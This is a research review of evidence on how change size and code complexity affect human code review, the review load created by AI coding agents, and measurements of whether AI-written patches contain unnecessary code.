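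Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 24 dropped out during the first large review and 13 during the second. Those who dropped out had less practice at reviewing than those who stayed and had done worse on the small change. The 35% therefore describes the more persistent and probably more skilled reviewers, and Baum and colleagues expect that a more representative group would show a stronger effect. Reviewers at work can't drop out in this way, but if they run out of patience they can ask for a smaller change or approve the current one.

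The experiment also differed from ordinary work in other ways. The participants did not know the program and could not ask the author questions, and the changes contained far more flaws than usual. These conditions applied to all three changes, so they cast more doubt on the exact detection rates than on the difference between them.

### Splitting a change without shortening it

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether splitting up a code change helps reviewers find its flaws. The participants were 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students, who first learned their way around a small arcade game by adding features to it. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files, which gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and reorganised some existing code. Half received everything in one pull request,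 and the other half received the new behaviour and the reorganisation as two pull requests. Both versions contained three seeded defects.

| Result for 14 reviewers in each group | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time in minutes | 14.2 | 13.4 | 0.66 |

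(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect.)

Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more flaws, but reviewers of the split change raised fewer false alarms. Screen recordings showed that they also opened related files more often to see how the code fitted together. This may explain the difference, because several of the false alarms came from reviewers who had not done so. In one case, a reviewer objected that only one class used a certain function, when others used it too.

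The result for false alarms is promising but fragile. It is based on seven comments, and di Biase and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes. A standard adjustment for the three kinds of comment alone would make the p-value of 0.03 no longer significant. An earlier trial by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues describe as preliminary, had more encouraging results. Students did better on review tasks when unrelated changes were separated, and took about as long.

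The lack of any gain in detection need not conflict with the results of Baum and colleagues, because the two experiments tested different things. Both of di Biase's groups had to read the same lines and find the same flaws, so splitting the change reduced neither the total size nor the complexity of the code. The whole change was also less than half as long as the smaller of Baum's two large ones. Only one participant found the third flaw, so the comparison in effect depended on the other two, and 14 people per group are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss. Di Biase and colleagues caution that splitting might matter more for larger changes, or for people who review many changes a day.

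The experiment is still a useful warning that splitting a bloated change into smaller pull requests, which removes none of the bloat, may not help reviewers catch more flaws.

### Size and effort in company records

Records of real reviews cover far more code than experiments can, but a detection rate cannot be calculated from them. Laitenberger and colleagues analysed 340 formal reviews at a Lucent site in Nuremberg that developed optical networking equipment. Of these, 101 were of code and the rest were of specifications and designs. In each review, several people, most often three, studied the material separately and then met to discuss it. The median piece of code had 1,450 lines, not counting comments.

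The researchers used path analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's association with an outcome is direct and how much runs through a second factor. They took logarithms of the variables and expressed each association in standard deviations. In the code reviews, an increase of one standard deviation in preparation effort went with an increase of 0.56 standard deviations in the number of flaws found. The direct association between size and flaws found was only 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Larger pieces of code also received somewhat more preparation (0.29), which adds an indirect association of 0.29 × 0.56 ≈ 0.16. The total association for size was therefore 0.29, about half that for preparation effort.

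Reviewers may still miss a larger share of the flaws in longer code. The outcome was the number of flaws found, and long code normally has more flaws to find. Suppose reviewers spend four hours on 500 lines with 10 flaws and another four hours on 2,000 lines with 40 flaws, and find six each time. The number found is the same, but the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 15%. Baum and colleagues give a similar reading of Rigby's open-source data, in which reviewers found more flaws in larger changes. That could happen even if reviewers found a smaller share of them. Cohen's study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco also lacks a count of the flaws that reviewers missed.

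The Lucent results are therefore compatible with Baum's experiment but do not confirm it. Laitenberger and colleagues cite evidence that larger pieces of code have fewer flaws per line. If so, the detection rate would fall less steeply than in the example. The clearest lesson is that reviewers prepared only a little more for large pieces of code than for small ones. More preparation went with more flaws found, although cause and effect could also run the other way, since reviewers who keep finding flaws have a reason to keep looking.

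Reviewers at another company behaved in much the same way. *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (2018) covers 8,329 reviews by 201 developers building an operating system for routers and switches. Changes of 601 to 800 lines took only twice as many days to review as changes one-tenth that size. When a change was large, a smaller proportion of the invited reviewers took part, and they left fewer comments per 100 lines, though this rate levelled off at about 600 lines.

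Part of that fall comes from the study counting every vote as a comment. A single approval of a ten-line change therefore produced a density of ten comments per 100 lines, while the same approval of a 500-line change produced 0.2. The drop in participation is better evidence that large changes discourage reviewers, because it does not have this problem. But the study did not measure how many flaws reviewers found or missed.

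In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) came closer to measuring missed flaws. They checked whether each file in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects later needed a bug fix. Files needed fixes least often when the pull request contained around ten files, and more often when it was very small or very large. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests may give reviewers too little context.

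Their measure is loose, though. Even among files in first position, 56.7% were later part of a bug fix, so it probably counts much routine maintenance on files that developers change often. Small pull requests may also be more common in troublesome parts of a program, where developers make repeated quick repairs. The number of files is also a poor indicator of complexity.

The findings on attention are clearer. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files would lower them by about 60%. Yet files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Comments are evidently a poor substitute for a count of flaws found, which further weakens the 2018 study as evidence about detection.

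### Intricacy without extra length

Most studies of code review vary size and complexity together or record only size. Researchers who study code comprehension have been more careful to separate the two. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) surveyed 95 experiments, and in 29 of them the researchers chose code samples that were similar in features such as length, naming and formatting.

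Fregnan and colleagues' *First Come First Served* (2022) changed only the order of the files under review, keeping size and complexity fixed. Everyone reviewed the same five files with the same two seeded defects, but each defect was in the first file for one group and in the last file for the other. The 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a defect in the first file than in the last, according to Rahman and colleagues, and they spent much less time on the later files. Since only the order changed, the difference must come from how reviewers spread their attention. This supports the idea that length alone can lower detection, because every unnecessary file leaves more of the change in the part that reviewers read least.

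Experiments on confusing code test the opposite case, in which the code is intricate but short. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) studied tiny patterns of valid code that tend to mislead readers, which they call atoms of confusion. For example, a person who reads `2 - 4 / 2` from left to right may get −1, but a computer divides first and gets 0. Writing `2 - (4 / 2)` makes the order clear. Because each pattern has a plainer equivalent like this, these patterns come close to the definition of unnecessary complexity.

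Gopstein and colleagues asked 73 people to work out by hand what short programs would do, and found that such patterns caused misunderstandings. In a second experiment, 43 people worked through longer programs and again made more errors on the confusing versions. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) repeated the first experiment in a different language with 132 computer science students. Each student saw seven short programs, drawn at random from versions with and without a confusing pattern, and wrote down what each would print. For seven of the 14 patterns, students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make a mistake on the confusing version.

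Multiples as high as 56 usually compare odds, which makes differences look larger than comparing probabilities does. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which some patterns raised error rates by up to 60%, which is probably a better guide to the practical effect. Langhout and Aniche found no reliable difference for the other seven patterns, so not all odd-looking code misleads people.

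In several of the pairs, the plainer version is longer, for example because it does in two steps what the confusing version does in one. Readers made fewer mistakes with these slightly longer versions, so length cannot explain the result. These experiments are the best evidence that intricacy alone can lead people to misread code.

People do not always recognise the code that misleads them. Langhout and Aniche describe a discussion on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about how to turn a true-or-false value into a number. The most popular answer used a compact one-line condition, and commenters called it the most readable. Gopstein and colleagues had found that this construct causes significant confusion. A reviewer who slows down only when code feels difficult may therefore not slow down for code that misleads them.

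The time programmers take to understand code may not show how likely they are to misread it. Langhout and Aniche describe an experiment by Ajami and colleagues in which 220 professional programmers interpreted short pieces of code that did similar things in different ways. The programmers found loops harder than simple conditions, and loops that counted down harder than loops that counted up. But the pieces that took longest were not necessarily the ones that caused the most errors. Names alone can also make a difference. *On the Generation, Structure, and Semantics of Grammar Patterns in Source Code* (2020) cites a study by Hofmeister and colleagues in which developers understood code 19% faster when its names were whole words rather than letters or abbreviations.

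Reading these snippets is very different from reviewing real code. Predicting what a few lines will print is only part of a reviewer's job, and a wrong prediction does not always lead to approving flawed code. Reviewers can also run the code, use its tests or ask its author. Many of the participants were students, who may misread constructs that professionals know well.

The patterns are common in practice. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) examined 14 large C and C++ projects and found one about every 23 lines. At that rate, a 490-line change would contain about 21. The study also found a strong correlation between the patterns and bug fixes. However, both may be more common in the difficult parts of a program, so the correlation does not show that the patterns caused the bugs or made reviewers miss them.

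### Evidence from AI-written code

Few of these experiments used code written by AI. Baum's and di Biase's participants reviewed human-written changes, and the work on confusing patterns used snippets that researchers had written or adapted. The effects may well apply to AI-written code, since a reader sees the same lines whoever wrote them. But AI-written code might be difficult in other ways, and reviewers might approach it with different expectations.

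The studies that use AI-written code mostly measure how well people understand it rather than whether they find its flaws. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested whether people could understand AI-written statements of what must be true after a piece of Python code has run. Participants did badly and were overconfident. The researchers also examined which features of the statements affected understanding, but this analysis was exploratory, so it can suggest that complexity matters but cannot establish this.

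In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers reported that they understood AI-generated code less well than code they had written themselves, and the researchers' measurements showed the same. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done." This is further evidence that effort matters, but comparing generated code with the developers' own provides little evidence about complexity, because people usually know their own code better than anyone else's.

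*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied people who wrote programs with AI coding agents. Participants whose JavaScript code had fewer lines, a smaller share of comments and a lower Halstead volume understood it better. Those who reviewed the agent's edits file by file also understood their code better than those who accepted the edits automatically. Both findings are correlations. Someone who understands the task well may give the agent better instructions and get shorter code, so good understanding could lead to short code rather than result from it.

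## How much code reviewers can read before their care declines

A team's review capacity is the time it can spend on review multiplied by the speed at which its members can read with care:

lines per week = review hours per week × careful lines per hour

Reviewers are overloaded when more code arrives than they can read carefully. Unnecessary length adds lines to review, and unnecessary intricacy slows careful reading, so either can overload a team.

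Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company, and the median respondent reported six to ten hours of review a week. That is well above the ideal reported in research cited by Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, where developers wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week.

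It is difficult to tell at what speed reviewers stop reading code carefully, because people can get through it at almost any speed. Reviewers in Baum's experiment went through the longest change more than five times as fast as the small one.

### The Cisco figures

The usual advice on reading speed comes from Cohen's study at Cisco. For ten months, ending in 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product before adding it to the main code. Smart Bear, the company that sold the review tool they used, ran the study and published the results. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives its recommendations:

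- Review no more than 200 lines at a time, or 400 at the very most.
- Read no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour.
- Stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at the very most.

The limits on lines and speed rest on defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density was much lower in reviews of more than 200 lines. It was also below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, according to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a sceptical blog post about the study.

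The time limit has less evidence behind it. AgileConnection derives it mainly from the other two limits, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour. But a reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour needs 80 minutes for the same code, so those limits do not imply this one. The article also appeals to the general finding that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes. In Baum's study, many participants dropped out, and those who stayed cut their second large review short. But they found at least as many flaws per minute in it as in the first, so tired reviewers may stop sooner without getting worse at spotting flaws.

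A vendor has an obvious interest in showing that companies need to manage their reviews, but the more serious problem is the measure itself. AgileConnection treats defect density as a measure of how effective a review was. But nobody at Cisco knew how many flaws the code contained, so density cannot show the detection rate. Suppose a reviewer finds eight flaws in a 200-line change and 16 in an 800-line change:

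| | 200 lines | 800 lines, equally flawed | 800 lines, half as flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Flaws found | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Found per 1,000 lines | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% | 80% |

Density halves in both of the longer changes, but the reviewer did worse in only one of them. Long changes may well have fewer flaws per line, as some research cited by Laitenberger and colleagues suggests. They might contain more routine code, for instance.

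The result for speed has a similar weakness. Density is the number of flaws found per hour divided by the number of lines read per hour. In the Cisco data, the number of flaws found per hour hardly depended on the size of the review, and 94% of reviews had fewer than 20 an hour. If a reviewer finds 15 flaws an hour, density is 50 per 1,000 lines at a speed of 300 lines an hour and 25 at a speed of 600. The lower density could mean that fast readers miss more flaws, or that they read faster because the code has fewer flaws for them to stop and describe.

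Smart Bear took a low number of defects found per line as a sign of poor reviewing in large changes, but as a sign that authors had already corrected their mistakes when they had annotated their changes before review. It checked a sample of the annotated reviews and found reviewers arguing with the notes and looking at other parts of the code, which gives some support to the explanation that authors had corrected their mistakes. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* still suggests that the notes may have steered reviewers away from problems, and points out that the study did not report how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines.

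The defect counts were also rough. Smart Bear did not fully trust the defect records in its tool, so it counted defects by reading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. It found no defects in 61% of them. It defined a defect as any code change that would not have happened without the review, which could include a better variable name.

The Cisco advice is still sensible. Someone who reads 1,000 lines in an hour has less than four seconds for each, which is too little for code that is at all difficult. But the data do not show that care drops at 200 lines rather than 100 or 500, and the right speed must depend on the code. For a rough calculation, 400 lines an hour is good enough.

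### A team of six whose incoming code doubles

Suppose that six developers each review code for eight hours a week at 400 lines an hour, and that one person reads each change. Together they can review 6 × 8 × 400 = 19,200 lines a week. Suppose also that they receive exactly this much code until they start using AI agents and the amount doubles to 38,400 lines.

They could double their review hours, but then each of them would spend two full days a week reading other people's code. If the hours stay the same, they have three other options:

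| Response | What happens |
|---|---|
| Let a queue form | Another 19,200 lines go unread each week, so after a month a new change waits four weeks |
| Read faster | Everyone reads 800 lines an hour |
| Approve without reading | Half of the code gets no human review |

Suppose the code has 10 flaws per 1,000 lines and careful reading catches half of them. Before the increase, the team received 192 flaws a week, caught 96 and missed 96. Afterwards it receives 384 a week. If the team reads half the code carefully and approves the rest unread, it still catches 96 but misses 288, three times as many as before.

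If reviewers find a fixed number of flaws per hour, as the Cisco data loosely suggest, reading all the code at double speed catches as many flaws as reading half of it at normal speed and approving the rest unread. Fast reading catches more only if doubling the speed cuts the detection rate by less than half. Approving some code unread lets the team choose the changes least likely to do harm. Fast reading is hard to notice, because a hurried approval looks the same in the records as a careful one.

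A queue keeps the detection rate up by delaying the work, and delays can become serious well before a team reaches its limit. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. The average wait, measured in average review lengths, is

ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the available review time in which the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy 40% of the time leaves each change waiting for about two-thirds of a review. If the code doubles, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and each change waits for four reviews, six times as long as before. The reviewer can still read every change as carefully as ever.

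Teams mix these responses. Newman and colleagues cite a study of a mid-sized company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The review load doubled too, and AI review largely replaced human review. Wang (2026) reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that the median wait for a first review at the software company Assembled rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted coding agents. The company then built an automated reviewer to approve low-risk changes.

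Some AI-written code gets no recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests written by AI agents and merged by established public projects in May and early June 2026, and found no human reviewer on 44.3% of them. The sample is small, and the share that nobody read is probably lower because the people who merged the code may have read it without leaving a review.

### Waiting time and reading time at hundreds of firms

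The largest study of how companies respond is Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Because firms adopted AI agents at different times, the study could compare changes in work at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that had not. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time a firm takes to approve a new tool varies for reasons unrelated to its growth.

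The August version of the paper covers 718 firms up to March 2026. In it, agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. A November revision covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its estimates:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
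| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Total review labour | +43.4% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the earlier version, also reports that reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, while pull requests stayed about the same size. The November estimates are consistent with this, since 44% more lines across 35.7% more pull requests is about 6% more lines per pull request.

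The longer wait is evidence of a shortage of reviewers, but not of less careful reading. Some waits have little to do with reading. A junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed could write code quickly, but only one senior colleague had permission to approve it and looked at it about once a week. Active review time measures attention more closely, though it probably includes time when the reviewer is doing something else. If each pull request took 58.5% more work and there were 35.7% more of them, total review labour would have more than doubled, but the estimated rise was only 43.4%. The most likely explanation is that active review time also includes time when authors are revising their code.

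Review labour and lines of code rose by almost the same proportion. If the two estimates are comparable, reviewers spent about as long on each line as before. Some of that time must have gone into rereading code they had sent back, which leaves a little less for the first reading. Even so, judging by these figures, the firms do not seem to have given up on careful review.

### Larger changes at Meta and elsewhere

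Meta's figures are higher. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per pull request merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year, while pull requests per developer rose by 51%. The authors attribute more than 80% of the increase in pull requests to AI agents. Multiplying the two figures (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1) suggests that the code submitted per developer roughly tripled, although the two may not cover exactly the same pull requests. Reading it all at the same speed would take a team about three times as many hours.

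Meta's reviewers did not keep up. The share of changes they reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Meta responded with a system that lets selected changes through without waiting for a human reviewer. It filters out sensitive code, scores each remaining change for risk and usually has a language model read it. By the time of the paper, the system had merged more than 331,000 changes. These changes caused serious incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers later reversed them at a third of the rate. This is encouraging but not a fair test of doing without human review, since the system selects the changes least likely to fail.

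Like Meta, other sources report that changes are getting bigger. Houck reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in data from DX, which studies developer productivity. Jellyfish, which supplied Chen and Stratton's data, found in a separate analysis, *Better Code, or Just Bigger?*, that AI-assisted pull requests were 18% larger. *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI* describes one firm where the median pull request grew from 66 lines to 210, and cites the Cisco study as a reason to expect that reviewers now overlook more.

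Chen and Stratton's results differ partly because of their method. They compare whole firms, including engineers who rarely use the tools, so the average could hide larger changes from the heaviest users. They also have a comparison group, which the before-and-after figures from Meta and the single firm lack. Pull requests have probably grown a lot where developers rely heavily on agents, but much less at the typical firm that has bought them.

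### Whether longer reviews catch more

Woodruff wrote that most teams respond to a flood of AI-written code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the November revision. On the revised view, longer reviews and more comments mean that reviewers are reading more carefully and catching more. This view also holds that code review is a bottleneck because it stops bad code, and that the unchanged number of bug reports is a sign that review works.

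The 39% increase in comments is good evidence against the idea that reviewers at these firms have mostly stopped paying attention, because people who approve code without reading it would not comment on it more. But reviewers can catch more flaws and also miss more if the code has got worse. Suppose a typical batch of changes used to contain 10 flaws, of which reviewers caught six, and now contains 20, of which they catch 11. They ask for nearly twice as many corrections, but the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 55%, and they miss nine flaws instead of four.

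A fall in the quality of the code that reaches reviewers is a realistic possibility, since Chen and Stratton's own model allows for it. The rules for review may also have changed. Woodruff mentions an engineer whose company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. That rule would lengthen reviews and add comments even if the code and the reviewers stayed the same.

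Bug reports are the study's closest measure of missed flaws. If reviewers were missing far more flaws, bug reports should eventually rise, so the lack of an increase is evidence against a collapse in detection, though weaker evidence against a moderate decline. Customers may find a bug months after a review, developers may fix problems without filing a report, and Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on outages. Firms that pay for software to track their engineers may also be more disciplined than most.

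The other field studies don't measure missed flaws either. The figures from Meta include reversals and incidents, but nobody counted the flaws in the changes that people reviewed. Company data can therefore show that reviewers have more to read and that code waits longer, but not what share of the flaws reviewers find.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Only about 9% of the people they emailed took part. They put the questions about how review had changed to smaller groups of roughly 240 to 320 people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding.

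Within those groups, 60% said they more often received changes that were too large, and 13% said less often. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Reviewers also reported feeling more drained by review than before (56% agreed and 24% disagreed) and having less patience and focus for it (53%). One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

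This is the most direct evidence that reviewers' care is declining, but it depends on their memory and their own standards. It does not necessarily contradict Chen and Stratton, because a developer can spend more hours on review each week and still feel that each change gets less attention than it needs, especially if the changes have grown. Pressure to clear a queue can also make reviewers read hastily. 42% felt pushed to review faster more often than before, while 13% felt this less often.

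Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for review, and most of those asked said it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet the people who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume, and were slightly more likely to be struggling. Newman and colleagues suggest that a heavy load leads people to use AI, which would explain the association even if AI does not make matters worse.

Respondents also picked the two most helpful remedies that did not involve using AI as a reviewer:

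| Remedy | Had used it or seen it in use | Named it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes first | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made their choices | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors wait until a change is ready before they request review | 41% | 15% |
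| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The team holds training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

The ranking favours remedies that many people had tried. Relative to the number who had seen them in use, size limits did almost as well as self-review, and training did better than either. Adding people or hours did poorly on both measures, which is surprising if review capacity is just hours times speed. One reason may be that some reviewers' hours are more useful than others'. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper, compared with the 17.2% they would have done if reviewers had been chosen at random. If only two people in the team of six understand the payment code, the team can review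 6,400 lines of it a week rather than 19,200, and the other four will not add much until they have learned it.

The two most popular remedies are for the author to remove obvious mistakes and to explain the purpose of a change before review. Both leave the reviewer more time for everything else. Newman and colleagues caution that they measured which remedies people found helpful, not which ones improved the results of review.

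Volunteer projects have even less control over how many hours they have. Debian, whose volunteers produce a free operating system, held a project-wide vote in 2026 on the use of language models. According to Newman and colleagues, its guidelines require a human to review every pull request. This rules out merging AI-written code unread, but it does not add reviewers. If Debian's volunteers receive more code than they have time to review, they will still have to let the queue grow, read faster or turn some of the code away.

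## Whether AI-written code is more complex than it needs to be

Agents have given reviewers more code to read, but much of that code may be necessary. The first premise of the argument is about unnecessary complexity, meaning complexity that a simpler known version would avoid. Two comparisons of AI-written and human-written code seem to contradict each other. In one, AI-written functions were shorter and simpler than human ones, but in the other, agents' pull requests contained more redundant code.

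### Shorter functions, more duplication

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from public projects with three AI-written versions of each. The models received a short description of the function, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder also received its name and parameters. The ChatGPT versions came from GPT-3.5 in April 2023.

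| Average per function | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: lines | 12.7 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Python: cyclomatic complexity | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Python: share flagged as insecure | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java: lines | 13.4 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Java: cyclomatic complexity | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Java: share flagged as insecure | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

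Nobody ran the code, so it is unclear how many of the AI versions did the same job as the original. Many probably did not, because the models were not given the rest of the project. A tool that looks for likely mistakes reported 213,264 unused parameters in Qwen's Python functions and 111,703 in DeepSeek's. The prompt had supplied the parameters, so an unused one often suggests that the model left out part of the job, not that it added surplus code. For example, a delivery-fee function that always returns 4 and ignores the customer's choice of express delivery is simple but wrong.

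The security figures come from a tool that searches for risky patterns, such as passing unchecked text to the operating system, and some of the code it flags may be harmless. Even so, short, simple code can be dangerous. All three models date from before 2025, so none of these figures can be used to judge the code that current agents write.

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) studied 3,858 whole pull requests to Python projects with more than 500 GitHub stars, taken from a public collection of agents' and people's contributions to open-source projects. Agents added only slightly more code per changed file than people did (23.8 lines compared with 23.0), and cyclomatic complexity hardly differed.

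The difference between agents and people appeared when the researchers looked for new functions that did the same thing as existing ones. For 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, they used a language model to turn every function into a list of numbers that represents what it does, then compared each new function with every function already in the project. Each pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match, where 1 means identical. Pull requests from agents averaged 0.29 and those from people 0.15, which suggests that agents more often rewrote something they could have reused.

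That comparison comes closer to the definition of unnecessary complexity, because the existing function may be the simpler known version. But a high similarity score does not prove that one function could replace the other, and nobody tested whether it could. The averages are also low for a best match across a whole project, perhaps because many pull requests added no functions and scored zero. If so, part of the gap might only mean that agents added new functions more often. Huang and colleagues do not report results for individual agents.

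The two studies are compatible. If an agent writes a neat four-line function for rounding prices in a project that already has one, Cotroneo's measures would rate the function as simple, and Huang's would rate the pull request as redundant. The models in Cotroneo's study wrote single functions rather than changes to a working program, so they had no existing code to reuse or duplicate. They were also older than the models in Huang's study.

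Huang and colleagues also classified reviewers' comments by emotion, using a model for English text. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's pull requests more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. They suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so that they overlook the duplication. The data cannot show this, because the redundancy scores cover one project while the emotion results cover all the projects, and nobody checked how reviewers responded to the redundant pull requests. Reviewers may see little point in getting angry at a program, and they can reject a change politely.

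### Repairs with a known smallest fix

A stricter test of whether code is needlessly complex requires a simpler version that works. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short, correct Python functions and introduced one or two small errors into each, such as changing "less than or equal to" to "less than". Undoing the errors was therefore a known fix of at most two lines. The researchers asked models to "fix and complete" each function and ran its tests on the result.

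In one task, changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, most of them to check and convert inputs in ways that no test required. Twenty models attempted the task, and among those that passed the tests on all five attempts, the typical repair inserted between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model.

Zhu and colleagues measured the share of a function's symbols that each repair changed and subtracted the share that the known fix changed. With reasoning on, the average excess was 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30 for GPT-5.5 and 39 for GPT-5.4. The functions had about 100 symbols each and the known fix usually changed one or two, so GPT-5.5 typically changed around 30 more symbols than it needed to. Its successful repairs also increased the function's cognitive complexity by 1.0 on average, compared with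 0.1 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 82% of the tasks, so an inability to fix the functions does not explain its rewriting.

A language model classified the 530 most heavily rewritten repairs from five models by what each repair added. About 64% contained broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again instead of fixing the existing solution, and 24% had extra features such as chart decorations. More worrying for a reviewer, 35% changed the function's output or side effects in ways the tests did not catch.

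People mostly agreed that the extra changes were unwelcome. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of successful repairs. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with less excess change 95% of the time. Separately, one person checked 100 heavily rewritten repairs and judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternatives and 4 were unclear. These are opinions about ease of review, since nobody had to find a flaw.

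The experiment gives clear evidence of unnecessary complexity, but in an artificial setting. The functions averaged ten lines, and asking a model to "complete" a function that is already complete may encourage it to add things. No people did the same task, so the results don't show whether models rewrite more than programmers do. All the models tested now have successors.

### Taking working patches apart

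Agents' changes to real projects are larger than the developers' own. *Refine After Generation* (2026) found about twice as many changes in agents' successful patches as in developers' patches, and lists possible reasons such as needless helper functions and edits to unrelated files. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) had a language model explain why working patches were longer than the developer's version, using categories such as overly defensive code. But it told the model to assume that the developer's patch was minimal, which partly presupposes that the extra code was unnecessary.

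Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested the patches instead. They collected 7,660 successful patches by 18 recent models and did the following with each:

1. Divide the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, counting a new file as one block.
2. Restore one block to its original state, leaving the rest of the patch in place.
3. Run the task's tests again. If they still pass, count the block as surplus.
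4. Put the block back and repeat with the next one.

In their example, an agent fixes a function that fails on an empty date. The patch contains the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable, but only the fix is needed to pass the tests.

Most of the patches fixed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from Python projects. On these tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but this figure compares everything the model wrote with only the developer's source code. Tests made up 61% of the edits that the task did not strictly need, code 21% and documentation 13%. When Goel and colleagues counted only code, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developer. The added tests were also useful. In a sample of patches, they caught 68% of the small bugs that the researchers introduced, while the task's own tests caught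 77%.

The other 932 patches came from DeepSWE, whose tasks are larger features in five programming languages. The table gives the surplus in the average patch for some of the newest models:

| Author | Surplus code blocks, SWE-bench Verified | Surplus code blocks, DeepSWE | Lines of code changed relative to developers, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 13.6% | 21.5% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.1% | 17.9% | 0.72 |
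| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.0% | 21.0% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K3 | 10.3% | 17.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.1% | 25.1% | 0.85 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.3% | 23.3% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% | 25.2% | 1.32 |
| Average of all models | 11.3% | 20.3% | 0.86 (median) |

On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less surplus code than developers did, and only three, all Gemini Flash models, left significantly more. Better models did not reliably leave less surplus code, and on DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more (a rank correlation of 0.59).

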